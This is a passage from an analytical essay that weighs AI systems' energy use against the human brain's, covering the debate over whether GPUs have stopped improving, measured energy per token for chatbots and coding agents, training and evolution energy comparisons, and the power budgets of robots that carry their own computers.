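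Conventional silicon probably can't do 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts, so Dettmers's argument against the same-budget claim is sound if his figure for the brain is right. But Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies only to digital chips that dissipate the energy of their signals and keep memory separate from processing. They leave out reversible, optical and analog computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that compute inside their memory.

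Other estimates of maximum efficiency have been much lower. In one model that Cannell cites, chips at their physical limits would still use a third as much energy as 2021 chips. Nvidia's 8-bit efficiency has nearly tripled since 2022, so if that model is right, improvement should be almost over. An earlier prediction put the maximum for 2005 technology at about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Frontier does several times as many, but it uses newer technology, so it doesn't refute the prediction. Still, a limit calculated for one generation of chips is a poor guide to later ones.

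### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers, by then a professor and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, returned to the subject in December 2025 with the essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen". His new argument depends less on how densely the brain packs its computation and more on the claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

To compute anything useful, a machine has to bring information together and then combine it. Smaller transistors make combining it more efficient, but Dettmers argues that the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. For example, the caches on a processor, which are small memories, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He writes that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second,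 but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to make those operations useful.

Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since improved only through "one-off features", which can each be added only once. These include 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that moves blocks of data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers, who is known for his research on low-precision numbers, expects further changes to number formats only to trade memory for speed or the reverse. He expects the gains from connecting GPUs more efficiently within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

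This matters for AI because, in his view, steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could get steady progress with roughly constant spending. Now spending has to grow exponentially, which he thinks can continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Even if all of this is true, it rules out human-level AI only if two more years of growth wouldn't be enough to reach it. Dettmers doesn't estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. His definition of AGI is even stricter than it was in 2020, because AGI must now do physical work too. He expects robots to have limited effects, since collecting data in the physical world is expensive.

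He thinks AI can do a lot of desk work. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He also disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of "Why AGI Will Not Happen" from his dictation. He thought people would still need to decide what the agents should do, because computing power is limited and somebody has to choose how to use it.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on low-level GPU software, answered within days, arguing mainly that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Besides the 20% figure for training, Together AI reports his estimate that inference programs often achieve less than a tenth of a chip's rated speed. At those rates, perfect software would make training at most five times as fast and could make inference more than ten times as fast. Fu also expects savings from training models with 4-bit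 numbers.

He adds that models lag behind hardware. The models people were using in late 2025 were trained on older chips, and it was not yet clear what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could produce. He also points out that models were already helping specialists with the difficult work of writing software for GPUs.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in a January 2026 FirstMark podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers emphasised memory movement and Fu emphasised unused capacity. Their positions conflict less than their essays' titles suggest. Chips are idle during inference largely because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers emphasises. Better software is also a one-off gain in Dettmers's sense, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. But a fivefold gain equals almost five years of hardware progress at 40% a year, so it could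 postpone the end of scaling well beyond 2027.

### What has happened since

Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 doesn't fit the sales data. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips bought in early 2023 provided 5.6×10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, and those bought at the end of 2025 provided 1.4×10¹². The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year after inflation. A bit-operation count multiplies each operation by the length of its numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise it. Shorter numbers alone therefore can't explain the improvement. Dettmers could still attribute some of it to other features on his list, but those features raised performance per dollar, which he said had stopped improving.

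The evidence from Rubin is mixed. Its 8-bit efficiency rose 83% without a shorter number format, contrary to what one would expect from his essay. The apparent fall in 16-bit efficiency fits his argument better, because it suggests that Nvidia improved low-precision arithmetic partly at the expense of everything else. Memory speed has also lagged somewhat behind arithmetic. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Rubin can read its memory about 2.8 times as fast as GB200, compared with the 3.5-fold increase in low-precision arithmetic.

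Whole systems have improved much faster than single chips. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that racks of its GB300 chips, a later version of Blackwell, do up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as Hopper when they run coding agents on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a manufacturer's best case. Blackwell's 8-bit arithmetic is only 1.47 times as efficient as Hopper's, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere. NVIDIA credits faster links among a larger group of GPUs and software designed for them. Dettmers expected these rack-level improvements to run out. They also show how much capacity Hopper systems left unused, as Fu argued.

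Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so those parts of the hardware have recently been improving faster than arithmetic.

AI systems have also kept improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high and ahead of the trend. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR found that this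 length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but no plateau appeared in the following year. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling extends to the end of 2027, so these results can't show whether it was right. They also reflect spending and software, not just chips. Capabilities could rise quickly while costs rose even faster, which is much of what he predicted.

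### Doing more with the same hardware

A better model can do the same work with fewer operations, and this saving multiplies with any improvement in the chip. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, writes the least power a system needs per unit of intelligence as

cF ÷ (ατ),

where c is the Landauer limit, F is how far the hardware exceeds it, α is the useful intelligence gained from each operation that erases a bit, and τ is the time taken. Even a chip with no waste at all (F = 1) would still benefit from a higher α. The formula assumes that intelligence can grow no faster than the number of erasures, which nobody has established, and it doesn't provide a value for α.

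Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the combined effect on language models small enough to run on a personal computer. They gave more than 20 models about a million questions, including real chat requests and science problems, and recorded the power the accelerator drew. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the known answer or, for chat requests, if another AI system judged it at least as good as a much larger model's. Each model's score was the share of questions it got right divided by the average power in watts.

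Between 2023 and 2025, this score rose by a factor of 5.3. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The best small models could handle 23.2% of the questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Newer chips also finish sooner, so the gain per joule was larger, at a factor of 18. Hardware contributed a factor of 5.9 to that gain. Energy per answer is the better figure to compare with a person, because people also take time to answer.

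An 18-fold gain in two years is about 4.2-fold a year, far faster than the 40% a year for FLOP per joule. That pace won't last long on this measure, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Going from 23.2% to a perfect score would be a 4.3-fold gain, and small models had already achieved a 3.1-fold gain. Harder questions would leave more room for improvement. We also can't infer much about ultimate limits from the hardware comparison, since it covers the change from one set of consumer and workstation chips to another.

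Software gains may allow human-level AI to run on less than the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s assumed in the years-to-parity table. Unlike hardware gains, they don't help a chip reach that rate on 20 watts.

### Brain-inspired chips

Some engineers have tried to copy the brain's efficiency more directly. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, contain circuits that behave like neurons and stay mostly idle until a spike arrives. A conventional chip processes every number in a layer whether or not it has changed. If only a few per cent of the neurons are active at a time, a neuromorphic chip could skip most of that work. It can also store each connection's strength beside the circuit that uses it.

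The evidence that neuromorphic chips make AI more efficient is much weaker than the evidence on GPUs. In the abstract of *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, Feng and Du (2026) credit Loihi with "1,000× energy efficiency" without naming a task or the machine used for comparison. Perrier ranks neuromorphic chips above GPUs and GPUs above ordinary processors, but this is an assumption in a worked example. A ratio from one task also may not carry over to another. A chip that computes only when spikes arrive does well when spikes are rare, but loses its advantage on a language model that uses most of its weights for every word.

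The cortical simulations that Senk and colleagues compared are a more useful test, because they involve the spiking activity that such hardware should suit. The cluster of reconfigurable chips, set up for that task, used only about a third less energy per spike arrival than the gaming graphics card. Reconfigurable chips are less efficient than purpose-built ones, so a neuromorphic chip might do considerably better.

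A thousandfold gain over Rubin on general AI work, if achieved, would bring efficiency to the equivalent of 7.6×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule. That would be enough for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 20 watts and would exceed the central estimate of the conventional ceiling. Dettmers's figure would still require efficiency thousands of times higher.

### Which claims depend on these trends

At least for machines made of silicon, the same-budget claim depends entirely on efficiency. At Rubin's rated efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 130 watts. Spending more money won't reduce that to the brain's 20 watts, so either chips have to become more efficient or the program has to need less computation.

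The affordability claim depends only partly on efficiency, because electricity is a small share of the cost. In the 2026 estimate for a 20-kilowatt machine, electricity was about a sixth of the hourly cost, so doubling the chips' efficiency at the same price per chip and the same speed would save about 8%. A fall in the price of computing saves far more. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price of a language model's output at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Energy could matter more later. Ho and colleagues point out that if chips keep getting cheaper while electricity doesn't, the limit on efficiency will eventually set a minimum price for computing.

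The any-budget claim depends least on these trends. Chips with Rubin's efficiency could supply Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s on about 130 megawatts at their rated speed, or up to 660 megawatts if programs used only a fifth of that speed. Microsoft's Fairwater design already draws 450 megawatts. Developers have been building larger machines while efficiency improves, and they could still do so if it stopped improving. As of 2025, the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year.

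## What AI systems consume compared with people

A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million human brains, but it answers thousands of people at once, each faster than a person could type. To compare it with one brain, we have to divide its power among those conversations and adjust for how much faster than a person it responds.

### How one machine holds hundreds of conversations

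A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one its GPUs have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. One reading can serve many users, as with the 1,000 copies in Cannell's estimate, so operators process requests in large batches. Batching increases output much more than it increases power draw.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models with public weights on seven sets of test questions, keeping the machines as busy as a popular service would. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct used about 3 joules for each token it wrote. Models of that size ran on a server with eight H100 GPUs, which together are rated to draw up to 5,600 watts. At 3 joules per token, that much power would produce about 1,900 tokens a second.

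People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, so a person talking produces about 3.3 tokens a second. The server can therefore generate text as fast as 560 people talking at once.

This saving depends on having enough users. A home computer usually serves one person, and in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates that it usually needs more energy per token than a data centre. Energy use also depends on the task. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia chips and found that energy use could differ 25-fold between types of language task.

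### Watts per conversation at human speed

The power that one conversation uses, slowed to the speed of human speech, is

watts = joules per token × tokens per second.

For the model above, that is 3 × 3.3, or about 10 watts, for the GPUs alone. Yang and Armour cite measurements from Google's services in which the total, including the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling, was about 1.7 times what the working chips used. With that overhead, the conversation takes about 17 watts, slightly less than a brain uses.

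Energy figures for commercial chatbots give a similar result. Google puts its median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 for large models in efficient data centres, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. It also finds that some well-known higher figures are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume unrealistic conditions. If a typical answer is 300 words, or 400 tokens, 0.31 watt-hours comes to 2.8 joules per token, or about 9 watts when the model produces text at talking speed.

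Informal estimates on internet forums put a model of GPT-4's level at 1 to 2 watts by this method, and a much larger one with 30 trillion parameters at 30 to 60 watts. The first figure looks several times too low, because such estimates start from a model's arithmetic, which accounts for only a small part of the energy needed to write text. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. At the H100's rated 8-bit efficiency, those operations take about 0.016 joules per token, but the measured figure is nearly 200 times as high. Some of the difference is the energy for reading the question, which Yang and Armour include. Much of the rest comes from moving data and from circuits that sit idle until it arrives.

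*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) also estimates energy use by arithmetic and gets low figures of 0.22 joules per output token for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.37 joules for one with 120 billion. At talking speed, the models would use 0.7 and 1.2 watts.

The forum figure for very large models is harder to check because the companies that run them publish so little. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather notes that Anthropic has released no energy figures per prompt or per token. One tool he used, which bases its estimates on price, gives about 2 joules per token for Anthropic's large Opus models, which would be about 7 watts. Price is a rough guide to energy use, so the largest models could still use tens of watts.

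A conversation's share of the power may be 10 or 20 watts, but nobody can run the model for one person on that much. The whole model has to stay in memory however few people are using it, and a server ready to answer one person draws far more than 20 watts. Per-conversation figures are therefore relevant to what AI costs to run, but they don't establish the same-budget claim.

### What long reasoning and agents add

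Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see little of it. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of configurations that had the same weights and hardware, with reasoning switched on in one and off in the other. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. The score fell in eight pairs, often because the model reached its output limit before finishing.

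Later tokens in a long answer also take more energy. A model stores a record of all the text it has processed and generated, and as the record grows, fewer conversations fit into the GPU's memory at once. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, the last tokens each took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones.

But a longer attempt can use less energy per correct answer if it is more likely to succeed. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates this effect for a small model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Doubling the length of the model's reasoning from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the energy per attempt from 89 joules to 299. Accuracy rose from 3% to 14%, so the energy per correct answer fell from about 3,000 joules to 2,100.

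Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results, use much more energy. At each step, an agent rereads the record of what it has done. Hausfather logged eight weeks of his own work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens of processing. About 96% of those tokens came from the agent rereading its own record, which takes less energy per token than processing new text because the GPUs have saved most of the calculations. Only about 0.4% of the tokens were output.

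He estimates that all this used 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330 depending on the method. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, some 600 times as much as an ordinary chatbot question uses. If we assign all the energy to the output, each token the agent wrote took about 48 joules, so an agent writing at talking speed would draw about 160 watts.

A single demanding prompt can use just as much energy. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), which proposes ways to cut agents' carbon emissions, cites an estimate of 33.8 watt-hours, or 81 joules per output token, for a prompt to GPT-5 with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of output and a high reasoning setting.

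| Kind of use | Joules per output token | Watts at talking speed |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, arithmetic only (*From Tokens to Watt-hours*) | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, GPUs only (Yang and Armour) | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B with Google's overhead | 5 | 17 |
| Coding agent (The Climate Brink) | 48 | 160 |
| GPT-5, long prompt with high reasoning (*AgentDecarbonizer*) | 81 | 270 |

Running several agents at once multiplies the power consumption again. On his heaviest day, Hausfather ran several in parallel on a large analysis of geographical data, and he estimates that they used 11 kilowatt-hours. That averages about 460 watts over 24 hours, as much as 23 human brains use.

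Talking speed, however, overstates how quickly a person produces text while working. A programmer may read and think for an hour before writing ten lines of code, and the brain uses 20 watts the whole time. For such work, it is better to compare the energy a person and an AI system each need to finish the same task.

### Energy per finished task

In an early comparison, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimates that AlphaGo, an earlier relative of AlphaGo Zero, used around 50,000 times as much energy as the Go champion Lee Sedol when it beat him in 2016. He puts Lee's energy use over two hours at 170 kilocalories, which is about 100 watts, the power of a whole body. At that ratio, AlphaGo would have drawn 5 megawatts. The ratio would fit a 1-megawatt machine and a 20-watt brain better, so Winfield may have combined two different comparisons.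 Either way, the whole machine was playing one game, so its energy use was not shared among other users.

Language models' energy use compares far better with people's on mathematics problems. Yang and Armour found that, for models that solved more than 80% of recent AIME problems, the GPUs used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Adding Google's overhead raises that range to between 2.6 and 85 watt-hours. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, so one who solves half of them uses 8 watt-hours of brain energy per correct answer, or 40 watt-hours counting the whole body. The most efficient of these models therefore use less energy than the contestant's brain, and the least efficient use about twice as much as the contestant's whole body.

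Models that are all good at the same problems differ 33-fold in energy use, which shows that their use has little to do with any minimum needed to solve those problems. Across the whole set of tests, Yang and Armour found that one model used 27 times as much energy as another that scored slightly higher.

For writing, the comparison depends almost entirely on which of the person's energy uses we count. Suppose someone takes an hour to write a 300-word page on a 50-watt laptop. The brain uses 20 watt-hours, the whole body 100 and the laptop 50. A chatbot can draft a page of the same length for about 0.3 watt-hours, less than a hundredth of what the laptop uses. Even the demanding GPT-5 prompt, at 33.8 watt-hours, would use less than the laptop. But if the person then spends half an hour correcting the draft, the laptop uses 25 watt-hours, and most of the energy saving comes from the half-hour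 the person no longer spends working on the page.

*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for programming. It used 12 tasks from three programming contests to compare people who wrote the code themselves with people who had help from a language model. The assisted work had 20 to 44 times the carbon footprint of the manual work and failed to produce a complete solution for half of the tasks.

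The study divides the footprint of the manual work into coding (91%), testing (9%) and debugging (0.1%), with no separate item for keeping the programmer alive. Including one could reverse the result. The world uses about 2×10¹³ watts for all purposes, including heating and transport, or 2,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. If the manual figure counted only a 50-watt laptop, adding the programmer's share of world energy would multiply it by 51. The assisted figure would have to include the programmer's share too, so it would be lower only if the assisted work took much less of the programmer's time.

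Whether to count the energy for a person's upkeep, such as food and heating, depends on the question. An employer who replaces an employee with a machine doesn't save that energy, because the person goes on living. A comparison of total energy use with and without the replacement should therefore include the person's upkeep on both sides or on neither. An estimate of the energy a society needs to get a certain amount of thinking done should include upkeep, since people can't think without it.

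### Energy for a day's work

An eight-hour day is a more useful unit than a contest problem for judging whether machines can do people's jobs. In the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an engineer with a background in energy estimates that work that would take an analyst eight hours requires 7 to 30 million tokens. The estimate is based on examples from SemiAnalysis in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 built financial models, charts and dashboards. The tokens would cost about $7 to $30.

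Two ways of estimating the electricity used to process the tokens give very different results. Hausfather's agents averaged 0.053 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, which gives 0.4 to 1.6 kilowatt-hours for the day's work. The forum post starts from prices, assuming that a million tokens cost $1 or slightly more, that about 60% of this pays for running the model, and that 12% of the running cost pays for electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. At $1, that gives 1.2 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, more than 20 times Hausfather's figure, and 8 to 36 kilowatt-hours for the day.

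Both methods depend on guesses about companies' private figures. Hausfather has to assume how much energy an agent uses to reread its record, and the forum post's estimate uses an assumed profit margin.

In eight hours, an analyst's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours and the analyst's body uses 0.8. By Hausfather's figures, the machine uses between 2 and 10 times as much energy as the brain, and between half and twice as much as the body. By the forum post's figures, it uses 50 to 225 times as much as the brain. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a day's work would cost $3.60 even by the highest estimate.

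These may be unusually easy jobs for a machine. The forum post's author used a central estimate of about 12 million tokens a day but allowed for up to about 100 million, because research, management and work that depends on judgement could take many more tokens. The author had assumed 140 million until a reader pointed out the SemiAnalysis examples. Failed attempts also use tokens, so a machine that succeeds half the time needs roughly twice as many per accepted result, and someone has to decide which results to accept.

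Letting a model write longer answers doesn't always raise its score in proportion to the extra energy used. When Yang and Armour raised the limit on answer length for four models, the models' scores on the latest AIME rose by 7 to 25 points. For the final doubling of the limit, one model used 1 watt-hour for each extra point and another used 239.

### Training and upbringing

The comparisons so far leave out the energy it took to produce the worker. Altman has defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*).

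A brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Over the same period, the body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours at 100 watts, and a person's share of the world's energy use is about 440 megawatt-hours.

Training a leading model takes far more energy. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) compares the energy used in the final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that means all the energy they use, at roughly 80 megawatt-hours each, the run took about 320 gigawatt-hours. Counting only household electricity would give less than 20 gigawatt-hours. That is implausibly low, because Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, and H100 chips would use 20 gigawatt-hours for that many 16-bit operations even if they ran at full speed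 and needed no cooling.

The final training run for Grok 4 used 320 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as 90,000 human brains use while growing up. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments and unreleased models. If the same is true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took as much energy as more than 360,000 brains use while growing up. Later models have probably taken more, since the power needed for leading training runs has been doubling every year.

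But a developer can spread the training energy over many copies of the model. If 90,000 copies of Grok 4 run at once, each copy's share of the energy for the final training run equals the energy one brain uses during a person's upbringing. A person may then work for 40 years, so if the developer replaces the model after one year, it would take about 3.7 million copies to match the person's figure per year of work. A 450-megawatt data centre could run 2.8 million agents at 160 watts each, so a successful model could come fairly close even on this measure.

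Developing a model already seems to add a modest amount to the energy of each use. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is only about twice the estimates for running the model alone.

However, because the copies all know the same things, they may be worth less than 90,000 people with different educations for work that needs many kinds of experience. This may not matter for work such as accounting, if all the workers need the same skills.

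### Does evolution belong in the comparison?

In the discussion of the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, one participant argued that training an exceptionally intelligent person takes at most 3 megawatt-hours, the energy the brain uses by the age of 20. The post's author objected that a child begins with about 700 megabytes of DNA, which took evolution millions of years to produce. An unknown part of an adult's ability comes from that DNA, and the 3 megawatt-hours don't include the energy used in evolving it.

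The participant replied that 700 megabytes is very little to write down. Setting that many bits would take about 6 picojoules at 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which is close to the Landauer limit. Evolution may have used many exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) to find the design, but that doesn't change the minimum energy physically needed to make another intelligent person.

That reply is right about physical limits, but it would settle the matter only for someone who already had the design. Engineers still have to find a design that works, and they can't tell from the genome's small size how much energy the search will take. A trillion-digit code can be quicker to find than a ten-digit one, depending on what the searcher knows.

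But AI models also depend on evolution and human history, because developers train them on text written by billions of people with evolved brains, schools and libraries. If a comparison includes the resources evolution used in a child's total, it should include some of those used over human history in a model's, but no one has a sensible way to decide how much to count for each.

To estimate how much energy it would take to repeat evolution in a computer, Winfield first estimated how much natural evolution used to produce humans. He calculated a lower limit of 8,000 exajoules by adding up the food energy of populations of seven ancestral species over about 3.5 billion years. His upper limit was all the sunlight available to living things over that time, or 5.7×10¹² exajoules.

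For artificial evolution, a programmer simulates a population of creatures, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The total energy is

E = g × p × e,

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy for simulating and testing one creature. Winfield put the energy for a simulated robot with about as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans* at 9 joules an hour, around 2,000 times what a real animal of that size uses. Scaling up to the human number of neurons and synapses, and allowing for longer tests, he arrived at 0.1 exajoules for one human-level creature. He then multiplied by a million to cover the generations, the population, other species evolving alongside and failed attempts, which he called "very optimistically" low. The result was 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

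That estimate makes artificial evolution from scratch look hopeless, as Winfield had suspected, but it rests on two large guesses. Developers have since made capable systems using much less energy. Training adjusts all of a model's weights a little after each batch of text, in directions calculated from the model's errors, whereas evolution can test a change only by building a complete creature. The 320 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4 is about 0.001 exajoules, so by Winfield's figures the whole training run used about a ninetieth of the energy needed to test a single evolved candidate.

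Winfield also conjectured that a realistic simulation of a person must use more energy than the person does. That may be true, but an AI system that does an analyst's work does not need to simulate the analyst.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do, and at what price

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that had been open for many years. OpenAI has announced such results in geometry, cryptography and complexity.

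AI agents have a more mixed record on everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

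Outside evaluators see the same rapid improvement. In METR's November evaluation, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

These abilities are expensive at the scale OpenAI uses them. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is more than most people earn in a year. Udinmwen reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and one researcher's agents may do the work of many people, but the spending figures don't measure how much of that work was useful.

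At $1 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 2.4 billion tokens. Those tokens take about 130 kilowatt-hours by Hausfather's conversion, an average of 5 kilowatts over 24 hours. They take 2,900 kilowatt-hours by the forum post's conversion, an average of 120 kilowatts. The median OpenAI researcher's agents therefore draw as much power as 270 to 6,000 brains, which is less than the 10,000 brains' worth drawn by Byrnes's first hypothetical server.

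These systems aren't yet human-level AI. They failed three-quarters of the harder tasks in writing code for running models, and a person who did that at work would probably lose their job. The results therefore don't prove the any-budget claim outright.

Stiefel and Coggan's method implies that surpassing one person would take nearly 50 times the world's total energy use, yet models running in existing data centres have solved long-standing mathematical problems. These results make it much harder to deny that human-level AI could run on the power available. Mathematics is only part of intelligence, so someone could still argue that the remaining abilities need impossible amounts of power. They would have to explain why writing reliable code for a data centre should take more power than the whole world uses when solving open problems in mathematics didn't, and why AI agents' success rate on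 research tasks doubled in seven months without power use rising on anything like that scale.

The argument from intractability is somewhat harder to refute by pointing to what AI systems can do, because van Rooij and colleagues were writing about machines that behave like people. A system can prove theorems and monitor training runs while behaving quite unlike a person. But the any-budget claim is about doing the work, and an employer may find a machine's work good enough even if it uses inhuman methods and makes mistakes no human would make.

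## Where a small budget does matter

Mass and energy use matter for a robot because it has to carry its computer and the battery that powers it, whereas a company can put a 20-kilowatt machine in a data centre without worrying about its weight. Power also matters when people want millions of machines, because they all draw on the same electricity supply. Some definitions of AGI include low cost or efficiency, so a large, wasteful machine may not meet them however well it works.

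### Robots that carry their own computers

Robots matter to the debate only if human-level AI has to do physical work. A machine that does accounts or proves theorems doesn't need a body. But Dettmers's 2025 definition of AGI includes physical work, so a machine that can't cook a meal or fix a pipe wouldn't meet it.

The battery in the Figure 03, a humanoid robot, holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. The whole robot therefore draws about 460 watts, roughly 23 times as much as a human brain. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a battery life of four hours for its 90-kilogram Atlas, or two hours with heavy lifting. Atlas can swap its own battery in three minutes, so short battery life is less of a problem in a factory than in the field.

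*Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes Jetson Thor, a computer Nvidia sells for such robots. It draws between 40 and 130 watts, and the developer kit takes up about 1.55 litres, almost the same volume as a brain. At full power it would account for 28% of the Figure 03's average draw, compared with about 4% for a 20-watt computer.

A computer that draws more power also needs a heavier battery. Lithium-ion packs store very roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so five hours of computing takes half a kilogram of battery at 20 watts and about 3 kilograms at 130 watts. It takes 25 kilograms at 1 kilowatt and 500 kilograms at 20 kilowatts, which is more than five times the weight of Atlas.

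In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when robots run modern AI models on board. An older Nvidia robot computer with 32 gigabytes of memory couldn't hold all the models needed for navigation and handling objects. On computers with enough memory, mapping and planning were up to 383% slower than on an A100 in a data centre. Slower computing also made robots 50% less accurate at handling objects, because they were acting on old information. Jetson Thor, a newer Nvidia robot computer, drained batteries up to 160% faster, which would shorten running time by about 60%.

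A robot can avoid much of this by sending its camera images to a computer elsewhere and receiving instructions back. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of a model that turns images and spoken or written commands into movements. The model took 458 milliseconds to respond on Jetson Thor and 76 on an RTX 4090, which can draw 450 watts. A robot that adjusts its movements 30 times a second would make about 14 adjustments while it waited for Thor. Even counting Wi-Fi delays, a powerful server nearby can respond up to about three times as fast as an on-board computer, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026).

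The connection then becomes the weak point. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts the average round trip to a cloud data centre at about 100 milliseconds, while fast movement control allows only tens of milliseconds. Pohland and colleagues found that a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay could lower accuracy at handling objects by more than 10%. The robot must also send video continuously, which can overload the network, and compressing the video lowered accuracy by nearly 20%. Still, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) finds that computing on the robot is better only when the connection is very slow, such as 4G or worse, or the data centre is far away.

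Engineers can also divide the work between a small model on the robot and a large remote one. Cao and colleagues alternated between a model with 7.4 million parameters and one about 400 times as large. The small model needed 21 milliseconds and 0.12 joules per decision on a low-power computer, while the large one needed 289 milliseconds and 40 joules on a workstation GPU. In tests where a real robot arm had to put a ping-pong ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup, the arm called the large model about 70% less often and succeeded just as often. On two simulated tasks with moving scenes, the combination succeeded more often than a large model alone, by 11 and 15.5 percentage points, because it reacted faster.

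These are simple tasks, and nobody knows whether the same division would work for a robot that could do everything a plumber does. But the results make it unlikely that a robot must carry all its intelligence in its body. A factory robot can rely on a nearby server, and one server can control many robots.

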